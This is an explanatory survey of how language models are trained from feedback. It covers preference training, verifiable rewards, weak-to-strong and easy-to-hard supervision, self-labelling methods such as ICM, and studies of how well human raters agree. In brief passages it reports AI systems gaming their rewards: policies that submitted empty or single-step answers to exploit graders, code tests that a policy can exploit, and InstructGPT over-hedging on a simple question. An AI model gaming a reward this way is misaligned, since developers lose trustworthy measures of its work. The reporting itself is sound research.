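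InstructGPT also followed some instructions of kinds that were rare in its training data, which was over 96% English and included very little code. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. When asked what a list was for in a short Python function, InstructGPT explained it, while GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions.

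These examples don't show that the model learned to understand code from preferences. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. They also note that the explanation of the list wasn't quite right. GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time, so it could probably already answer but didn't do so consistently. The examples also leave out the model trained only on demonstrations, which might have done just as well.

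Some preferences generalised too far. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Preference training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original training reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

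### Why verifiable rewards took over in mathematics and code

Developers now rely mainly on verifiable rewards to train models in mathematics and code. The model writes a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer, and an automatic verifier scores the answer. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, call this the "de facto method" wherever answers can be checked this way.

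The stronger reasons for the change are practical. A script costs less than a rater, and it can check the final number in a competition problem against the answer key even when no affordable rater could follow the working. The theorems about lost strength of preference don't explain the change, because comparisons that allow ties lose nothing when every answer is either right or wrong.

A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy trains against it. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early reward model, the summaries improved and then got worse, until the reward model tended to favour the ones that raters liked less. A rule that matches answers gives the same verdict however long training continues, which lets developers train for longer. (Tests for code can have gaps that a policy learns to exploit.)

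The disadvantage of rewarding correct answers is that most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Bhaskar and colleagues compared models trained mainly on mathematics with models of similar size trained on preferences, using three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing. The mathematics models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4, while the preference-trained models averaged between 42.4 and 54.1.

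### Reasoning before an answer that a reward model scores

Those preference-trained models also reasoned at length before answering. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether such reasoning could help with requests like drafting an essay outline or planning meals. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then its answer, and a reward model trained on preferences scores only the answer. They used about 7,500 prompts from real users, and for every model that reasoned, they trained a matching one without reasoning, using standard RLHF.

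Across six pairings built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), reasoning raised the average chat score by three to eight points. The best model averaged 54.1 on the four benchmarks, just above the 53.2 of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o scored higher on one of them, ArenaHard, by 32.1 to 22.9. Language models judged the responses on these benchmarks, but a separate human evaluation also favoured reasoning.

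Most of the runs began with demonstrations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may account for some of the quality. Two pairings skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The reasoning version of Llama trained this way averaged 15.6 on the chat benchmarks, compared with 10.1 for Meta's own instruction-following version of the same model, which had trained on more than 25 million examples. Preferences replaced demonstrations here, at least for chat. Meta's version scored higher, 30.8 to 28.7, on a wider set of seven benchmarks that included general knowledge.

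### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on mathematics with a verifier differs from training on chat with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model without access to an answer key.

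In the table, MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests, HumanEval is a programming test, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks scored by language models. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
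| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics and programming scores improved by similar amounts in every run. A model trained only on chat requests came within a point of the verifier-trained model on MATH500 and HumanEval. The verifier-trained model scored slightly higher on AIME, the hardest of these tests, and on a second programming test that is not in the table.

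The chat scores varied much more. Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model, but in their results the prompts appear to matter at least as much. Switching from the verifier to the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while switching from mathematics to chat prompts with the same reward model added 27. No run used a verifier on chat prompts, which have no answer key, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reward model from that of the prompts.

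The ranking stayed the same when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, although the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard shrank from 15 points to 8. The ranking was also the same for a model with eight billion parameters. Training with both rewards, first the verifier on mathematics and then the reward model on chat, gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, higher on both benchmarks than any run in the table.

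Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on 5,000 demonstrations instead. Chat demonstrations lowered its MATH500 score to 46.2 and its AlpacaEval 2 score to 2.6. As in the Reddit experiment, this is a weak baseline, because the demonstrations came from an existing collection of chatbot conversations, not from experts.

### Whether the reward or the pretrained model did the work

All these experiments measure the quality of the trained policy, which is what a developer most needs to know, but they don't show where that quality came from. The agents in the 2017 experiment started untrained, so they must have learned the goal from the comparisons. A language model, however, has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before anyone compares its answers, so training on those comparisons may only bring out abilities it already has.

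The programming results suggest that training drew out ability the models already had. HumanEval scores rose by about 24 points after training on mathematics prompts, almost none of which involved programming. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.9 before training, compared with 58.5 for the smaller Qwen model, and between 84.8 and 90.2 afterwards, whichever reward it was trained on. The larger model is unlikely to have had less programming ability, so its low initial score probably reflects a failure to use the ability it had. About 1,000 chat prompts were also enough to produce most of the gains in mathematics and programming, while the chat score was still rising at 5,000.

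Yin and colleagues argue that training improved the reasoning itself. On MATH500, the share of answers with reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% to around 20%, and badly formatted answers were already rare before training. Trained models also solved more AIME problems than the original when each had 32 attempts, which suggests that they didn't only become more consistent. But rewards with very different information produced nearly the same improvement, so most of it can't depend on the mathematical information in any particular reward. Their main experiments don't include a run with random scores, which would show how much of the improvement needs an informative reward.

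The evidence that the reward model matters is better for open-ended answers. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same Llama policy on the same prompts with three reward models, all built on Llama 3.1. The average chat score was 14.8 with the weakest reward model, 35.4 with their usual one and 39.0 with the strongest. But the strongest also lowered the policy's score on a general knowledge test from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7, while the usual one left it at 61.7. A reward model that produces higher chat scores than another can therefore still do more harm to the policy's general knowledge.

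The reward model is also pretrained. The one Yin and colleagues used was twice the size of the policy it trained, and they suggest it may recognise correct reasoning without an answer key. If so, some of that ability came from pretraining rather than from the preference labels.

Stiennon and colleagues tested what their reward model had learned by having raters make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, so the model favoured longer summaries more than people did. They also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about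 1.8.

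## Experiments with weak labels, easy-task labels or no labels

If training mainly brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has, the labels may only need to be good enough to indicate which abilities to use. Researchers test this idea by training a model on cheaper labels and scoring it against gold labels withheld from training. The cheaper labels may come from a weaker model, cover easier problems, or be produced by the model itself.

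In most of these experiments, researchers also train a second copy of the model on gold labels, the best supervision available, and treat its score as a ceiling. The gap between the two scores measures how much performance the model loses by training on poorer labels. Researchers can run this comparison only on tasks that already have good labels, but developers want the methods for tasks that nobody can label well.

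### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on gold labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

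They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the large model trained on gold labels answers 90%, and the large model trained on the supervisor's labels answers 75%. Training on the supervisor's labels then recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the model trained on gold labels, or half the gap. If the large model copied the supervisor exactly, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

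Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied by task. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors and almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. In reward modelling, students had to predict raters' choices in the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

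A student can beat its supervisor because it has trouble learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they were trained to agree. On the language tasks, they then added a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

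This experiment may make the method look better than it would with human supervisors, because its supervisors were models. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they could imitate people's mistakes much more easily than another model's. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main differences between their experiment and the case they care about, where people supervise the model.

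The measure can also be positive when training has made the model worse. Suppose the large model in the example above could answer 80% of the questions correctly without any training on the task. Training on the supervisor's labels would then have lowered its score by five points, even though it "recovered" half the gap. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer to measure from the strong model's own untrained score, and report that an untrained strong model can do much better than a trained weak one.

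### Why reward modelling did worse

The poor result on reward modelling matters most here. Burns and colleagues list its cause as an open question, though their experiments offer some clues. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. This explains only part of the shortfall. Stopping training at the best moment raised the share of the performance gap recovered by only about five percentage points, and nobody could identify that moment without gold labels.

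Another change made more difference. Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the dataset, both good and bad, without telling it which responses had won. This added 10 to 20 points. Together with stopping training at the best moment, it brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, similar to the other tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the relevant distinctions more prominent inside the model. However, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may also have picked up hints about what good answers look like.

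Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that the gold labels in this task are themselves preference labels. A large model can correct a supervisor's arithmetic from its own knowledge, but if raters had learned to favour a certain length of answer or a certain way of declining a request, the model would have no independent way to know that. If this is the reason, the result shows that weak labels convey particular tastes badly, but it does not show how well they would convey a standard of correctness.

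Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward models' accuracy. They did not train a policy against them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model of this kind would stay reliable when a policy is trained to maximise its score.

### Right answers to easier questions

Weak labels cover the hard cases, but unreliably. The alternative, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to label only the easy cases, where people are reliable, and hope that the training carries over to the hard ones.

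Hase and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions: school science, school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia that requires several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They separated easy from hard in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. For each, they compared a model given easy examples, the same model given hard examples, and the same model given none, all scored on hard questions. Their measure is

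supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. In most of the tests, this share was between 70% and 100%, and it hardly varied with model size or training method.

Some of those methods used only eight or ten examples, placed in the model's prompt. Ten questions are too few to teach anyone college physics, whether they come from school or college courses. The examples must have been showing the model what kind of task it faced, and an easy example does that nearly as well as a hard one. Hase and colleagues give a similar explanation, that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has. A high percentage therefore means only that hard labels would have helped little more, and the model may still have done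 poorly on the hard questions.

Hase and colleagues found that when hard labels cost more or contained more errors, training on easy labels sometimes gave better results on hard questions. Experts charge more to label hard questions and get more of them wrong. The paper cites evidence that people with or studying for a doctorate can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems. There were also signs that the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large. The largest gap tested was from third-grade examples to college questions, so the results are little guide to questions that no available expert can answer.

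### A grader trained on easier mathematics

Hase and colleagues trained models to answer questions, whereas Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model to grade answers. They reasoned that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so judging should carry over better to harder problems. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Their method received questions and solutions from levels 1 to 3, which counted as easy, but only questions from levels 4 and 5.

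They first trained a generator, which writes solutions, on worked solutions to the easy problems, and then trained a grader on the same problems. The grader is a process reward model, which reads a solution line by line and predicts whether each step is correct. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the whole solution is right. Both kinds learn here from labels that mark a step or an answer as right or wrong, not from preferences. The experiment therefore tests how far a grader's judgement of correctness generalises beyond the easy problems, but not whether a grader could learn that judgement from comparisons.

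Sun and colleagues then used the grader on problems of all five levels, in two ways. In the first, which they call weighted voting, the generator writes many solutions to a problem and the grader scores each one. The final answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. If three solutions that give 12 score 0.2 each and two that give 15 score 0.7 each, 12 would win a simple majority vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.4 to 0.6. The second way is reinforcement learning, with the grader's scores as the reward.

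Re-ranking gave the stronger results. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems from all five levels. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having many attempts. A generator of the same size, trained on easy problems, scored 25% to 32% with one solution and 43% to 46% with a majority vote among 256. The grader improved on this, and its advantage over majority voting was greater on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the best evidence in the experiment that its judgement carried over to harder problems.

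Reinforcement learning produced the most often quoted figure, 34.0% for a seven-billion-parameter model. The breakdown by difficulty makes it less impressive. The table shows percentages, based on one answer per problem from each model.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
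| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then repeated DPO on easy problems, with the grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then repeated DPO on all problems, with the grader | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| Worked solutions, levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

Nearly all of the gain came on the easy problems. On the hard ones, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. Judging by these percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the gain on them was about three more problems solved. Of the two methods that used the hard questions, one did no better on them than the same grader used on easy questions alone, and the other did clearly worse.

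The step labels behind these results also came from an automatic method, Math-Shepherd, rather than from people. It marks a step by how likely it is to lead to the known final answer. When Sun and colleagues used human step labels and weaker worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of about seven problems, and overall accuracy from 19.8% to 29.4%.

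In a smaller test on programming problems, the grader learned from whether solutions to introductory problems were correct, then chose among 16 attempts at each harder problem. For a 34-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition-level problems, the number solved completely rose from zero to three out of 100.

### Labels that a model gives itself

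If labels only select among abilities a model already has, perhaps the model can make that selection without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels for unlabelled examples that make sense together. Developers then fine-tune the same model on those labels.

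Suppose the model has to label four statements about the paracetamol syrup, which contains 120 mg in every 5 ml:

- 300 mg is 12.5 ml.
- 300 mg is 15 ml.
- 240 mg is 10 ml.
- 240 mg is 12 ml.

Labelled true, false, true, false, the set follows the arithmetic. If we hide any one label and show the model the other three, it can guess the missing one with some confidence, say 90%. Labelled true, false, false, true, the set follows no rule, and the model's guesses might be no better than even. ICM prefers the first set because each label is easy to predict from the rest. Its score is

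U = α · Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where the sum runs over all the examples and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42, for the first set, and 4 × ln 0.5, or −2.77, for the second.

The score needs its second part because setting all four labels to "true" would do even better on the first. The model could then predict each label almost perfectly, but the labels would contradict each other, since 300 mg can't be both 12.5 ml and 15 ml. Wen and colleagues supply a simple consistency rule like this for each task. For comparisons, the rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

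Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any resulting contradiction. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and shrinks as the search goes on. A fall of five points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. Accepting lower scores early on helps the search escape from a poor set of labels, and ICM lost only some accuracy even when all the starting labels were wrong.

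The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources. The four tasks, in order, are identifying correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, identifying true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses, and identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Gold labels | Crowd labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
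|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Chatbot responses (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of the gold-label ceiling on the three tasks that had one. Wen and colleagues write that they at first found this too good to be true. They reran the method on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

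In the comparison with crowd labels on Alpaca, each training label recorded one person's choice, while the test answer for each pair was the majority choice of four people. ICM was therefore 2.5 points better than a model trained on individual choices at predicting what a small group would prefer. That fits the argument that averaging removes individual error, but it doesn't show that either model could judge answers better than people can.

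The blog posts come closer to showing that, because the bloggers had stated their own gender and the correct answer wasn't a matter of opinion. Five freelance annotators picked the right post 60% of the time, while a model trained on ICM's labels did so 80% of the time. The researchers chose the task to study a skill in which models exceed people, not to predict anyone's gender. An expert in linguistic style might have done better than the freelancers, but labels from ordinary raters would have been a poor substitute for gold labels here, and the model did better without them.

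Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the poems or the question indicates that the sun matters, so a search for coherent labels would find this rule only by chance. A few hundred comparisons from that person would have made the rule obvious. Preference labels therefore provide information about arbitrary tastes that no amount of pretraining can.

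### An assistant trained without human labels

The most ambitious test used Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models in 2025. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of the model label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, using a form of ICM they had adapted to long texts. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

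The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality for those tasks, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

However, the assistants' scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, not from people or an answer key. If that model shared a weakness with the two reward models under test, such as favouring a certain style, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The result shows that training on ICM's labels led to about as high a score from a production reward model as training on human labels did. This is useful to a developer, but it is a weaker result than matching gold labels.

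On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. The human-label model also reached 66% on the two most difficult parts of the test, hard chat questions and mathematics, where most of the others scored close to chance. Training on 5,000 ICM labels beat training on 512 human labels by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. With Haiku, ICM also slightly beat 5,000 human labels.

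In the Sonnet results, the model's own labels did well on chat, where taste matters, and human labels added most in mathematics and code. This doesn't fit the division of labour that the poems might suggest, in which people supply tastes and the model works out what is correct. Presumably the model had already learned from its training text what people find helpful in conversation. Whether a model can do without human labels seems to depend more on how well it has already learned what it is asked to judge than on whether the question has a right answer.

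### Grading steps without labels

Labels for individual reasoning steps are especially expensive because someone qualified has to read every line. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a grader, similar to Sun and colleagues', without any step labels or answer keys.

One method starts by using a language model to estimate where a solution first goes wrong. For each possible position, it inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect one, then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to those signs. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the plus after step one and 0.6 to the minus after step two, the hypothesis that step two contains the first error scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.6, or about −0.62. A lower score means that the hypothesis is less plausible according to the model.

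Gadetsky and colleagues then score about 13 solutions together, so that the signs on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. They train the grader to choose error positions that make this joint score high. As with ICM, the grader can achieve this trivially, here by marking every solution as flawless or placing every error in the first step, so they subtract a penalty when more than three quarters of the choices collapse in this way.

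The trained grader clearly beat the original model used directly as a judge on a benchmark of solutions in which people had marked the first error. On a combined measure of how well each recognised flawed and flawless solutions, the grader scored 58 to the original model's 50 on the easiest set of problems, and 40 to 27 on the hardest. The grader was still not very good at finding errors, locating the first mistake in only 34% of the flawed solutions in the hardest set.

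Even so, it seemed as useful as graders trained with labels. When it picked the best of eight solutions to each mathematics problem, its choice was correct 60.1% of the time. Nine supervised graders scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and a perfect grader would have scored 69.1%. The narrow spread suggests that this test can't distinguish good graders from mediocre ones, so the result doesn't show that step labels are worthless.

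When used as a reward for reinforcement learning, the unlabelled grader was unexpectedly harder to exploit than a supervised grader, which had the same design and training solutions but also had step labels. Policies exploited the supervised grader quickly. One model with seven billion parameters collapsed within 50 rounds of training with the supervised grader but finished without trouble with the unlabelled one. Another model learned to exploit both. It began submitting empty answers to the supervised grader after about 30 rounds and single-step answers to the unlabelled one after about 100. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know why the unlabelled grader was harder to exploit.

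A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it also averaged about four points higher than one trained with a reward for correct final answers. But all the policies in these tests were Qwen models, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models improve on such benchmarks even when the rewards are random. The method used no labels for whether a step was correct, but it still relied on some human feedback, because the grader started from a version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

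### Stress tests

ICM favours any coherent set of labels. Labelling by correctness makes labels predictable, but labelling by some other feature of the dataset may do so too. If half the replies about paracetamol were kind and half were curt, labelling every kind reply as true would produce a very coherent set. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because truth is the most noticeable difference between their examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The paper introduces datasets that lack one or another of these features.

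The experiments covered methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only for easy tasks. Most were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and leave the model unchanged. Instead of ICM, the experiments used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompt. Earlier work had found this procedure about as accurate as ICM.

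The first change introduced an irrelevant feature that the models could rely on. Each example paired a right and a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem and added a line such as "a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation on one of the solutions, most lost less than five points, and with a change of tense, less than two, so the loss depended on how strongly the feature stood out to the model.

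A second dataset contained political statements labelled both for accuracy and for left or right leaning. Every method answered the question about political leaning when the prompt asked it. When the prompt instead asked whether the statement was accurate, most methods' answers still matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels.

Unbalanced data was less consistently harmful. Two probes trained on arithmetic solutions did unexpectedly well when every solution in the training set was wrong, and noticeably worse when every solution was right. In a more practical test, Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. Guessing would score 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75. It was a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is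 larger, so the lack of malicious examples couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one.

The last test mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give confident scores to the arithmetic and middling ones to the opinions. Every method scored below 60% on a measure where 50% means equal confidence in both and values near 100% mean confidence only in the arithmetic. Some of these methods had ranked the arithmetic solutions quite accurately, so the problem could not be detected from their accuracy alone.

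Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones at the same time, so that the easy labels might rule out irrelevant features. The other combines the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, in case at least some of them track the truth. On the political statements, some of these combinations were the only methods whose answers followed accuracy more than political leaning. They helped little elsewhere: none scored above 0.75 on the command sequences when malicious examples were rare or absent, and none reached 60% on the test with opinions. An existing technique for cancelling out irrelevant features made no appreciable difference to the problem with the professor.

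These tests did not include any method that fine-tunes the model, so they don't directly show that ICM, or a grader like Sun and colleagues', would fail in the same way. Some of the datasets are also artificial, and few developers would encounter a mixture of arithmetic and political opinion. Still, any method that relies on a model to work out what its labels are supposed to mean probably shares the weakness these tests expose. A developer who used such a method where no gold labels exist would get confident, coherent labels whether they matched the truth or the professor's opinion.

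## Studies of how well human raters judge

Developers can ask people to check the labels a model gives itself, but how much this helps depends on how often people are right. Most studies instead measure how often people agree, which is easier because it requires no gold labels. Low agreement limits how accurate the average rater can be, but raters can also agree on the wrong label.

### How often experts agree

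Patwardhan and colleagues found that the experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time, despite spending over an hour on each comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them made the same choice 71.4% of the time.

Two people who chose at random would agree on half the pairs. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

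kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. For the research reports, kappa was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. It was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Experts agreed more on subjects where they could check facts, but even there they were only about halfway between chance and full agreement.

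Doctors do no better. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with chatbots, in which physicians judged whether each reply met particular criteria, such as handling an emergency referral properly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they answered yes 77% of the time, and two physicians who gave that many yeses at random would split on only 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.36.

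Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out bad raters would not have resolved the disagreement.

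When a conversation was ambiguous or left out something a doctor would need to know, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high. An example would be a parent asking about paracetamol without giving the child's weight. Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Developers could reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing details, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

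Experts can agree almost perfectly if the question is narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters from the relevant field checked individual criteria, which had been filtered to keep mainly factual, quantitative and structural ones. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. Pharmacists would presumably agree as reliably on whether a reply gives 12.5 ml, but much less on which of two replies is better overall. Narrow questions produce more consistent labels, but they leave out much of what GDPval's graders were weighing.

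### What disagreement does and does not cap

If one answer in each pair really is better, then whenever two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. Experts who disagree on 29% of pairs must therefore be wrong at least 14% of the time on average, and a developer who treats single expert labels as gold labels accepts at least that error rate.

This limit on individual labels does not apply to a model trained on many of them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their preferences, and considers its own model's 65.7% accuracy most of the way to that bound. The bound looks too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always chose what the majority chose would match a randomly picked expert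 about 86% of the time.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether chatbots support their users' control over their own decisions. Its 468 crowd workers agreed poorly with each other. The average worker's agreement with the mean score of the others was 0.32 on another chance-corrected scale, while OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' mean score at 0.58 on the same responses. The averaging argument would imply this higher agreement whether or not the workers' mean score was right.

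### Experts compared with other raters

Non-experts often agree with each other about as much as experts do, so agreement figures alone can't reliably show whether raters are experts. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers with no required expertise judged which of two answers was more helpful. Leaving out ties, they agreed on 69.3% of the engineering questions and 77.2% of the cooking questions. The tests were small, with 60 pairs in each subject, and the material was probably much quicker to read than a GDPval deliverable.

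Fewer studies compare experts and non-experts on the same items. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) includes a small comparison using answers that draw on retrieved documents. The experts agreed more often than the crowd workers, but neither group produced a reliable vote on the 30 items. Experts were also more willing to call two answers equal, while crowd workers tended to choose one. Allowing ties may therefore be less effective at keeping choices based on style out of the data when the raters aren't experts.

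Another comparison uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which crowd workers chose the better of two chatbot replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with those workers about 63% of the time. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 new crowd workers to judge pairs of chatbot replies, and they matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the pairs may have had no clearly better reply, but researchers still train reward models on these labels.

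Reported agreement is far higher in more recent datasets, partly because of how developers process the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA from over 6,400 people. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. The dataset's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.89. It is almost the same for science (0.894), code (0.897) and general requests (0.896), although general requests needed no specialists.

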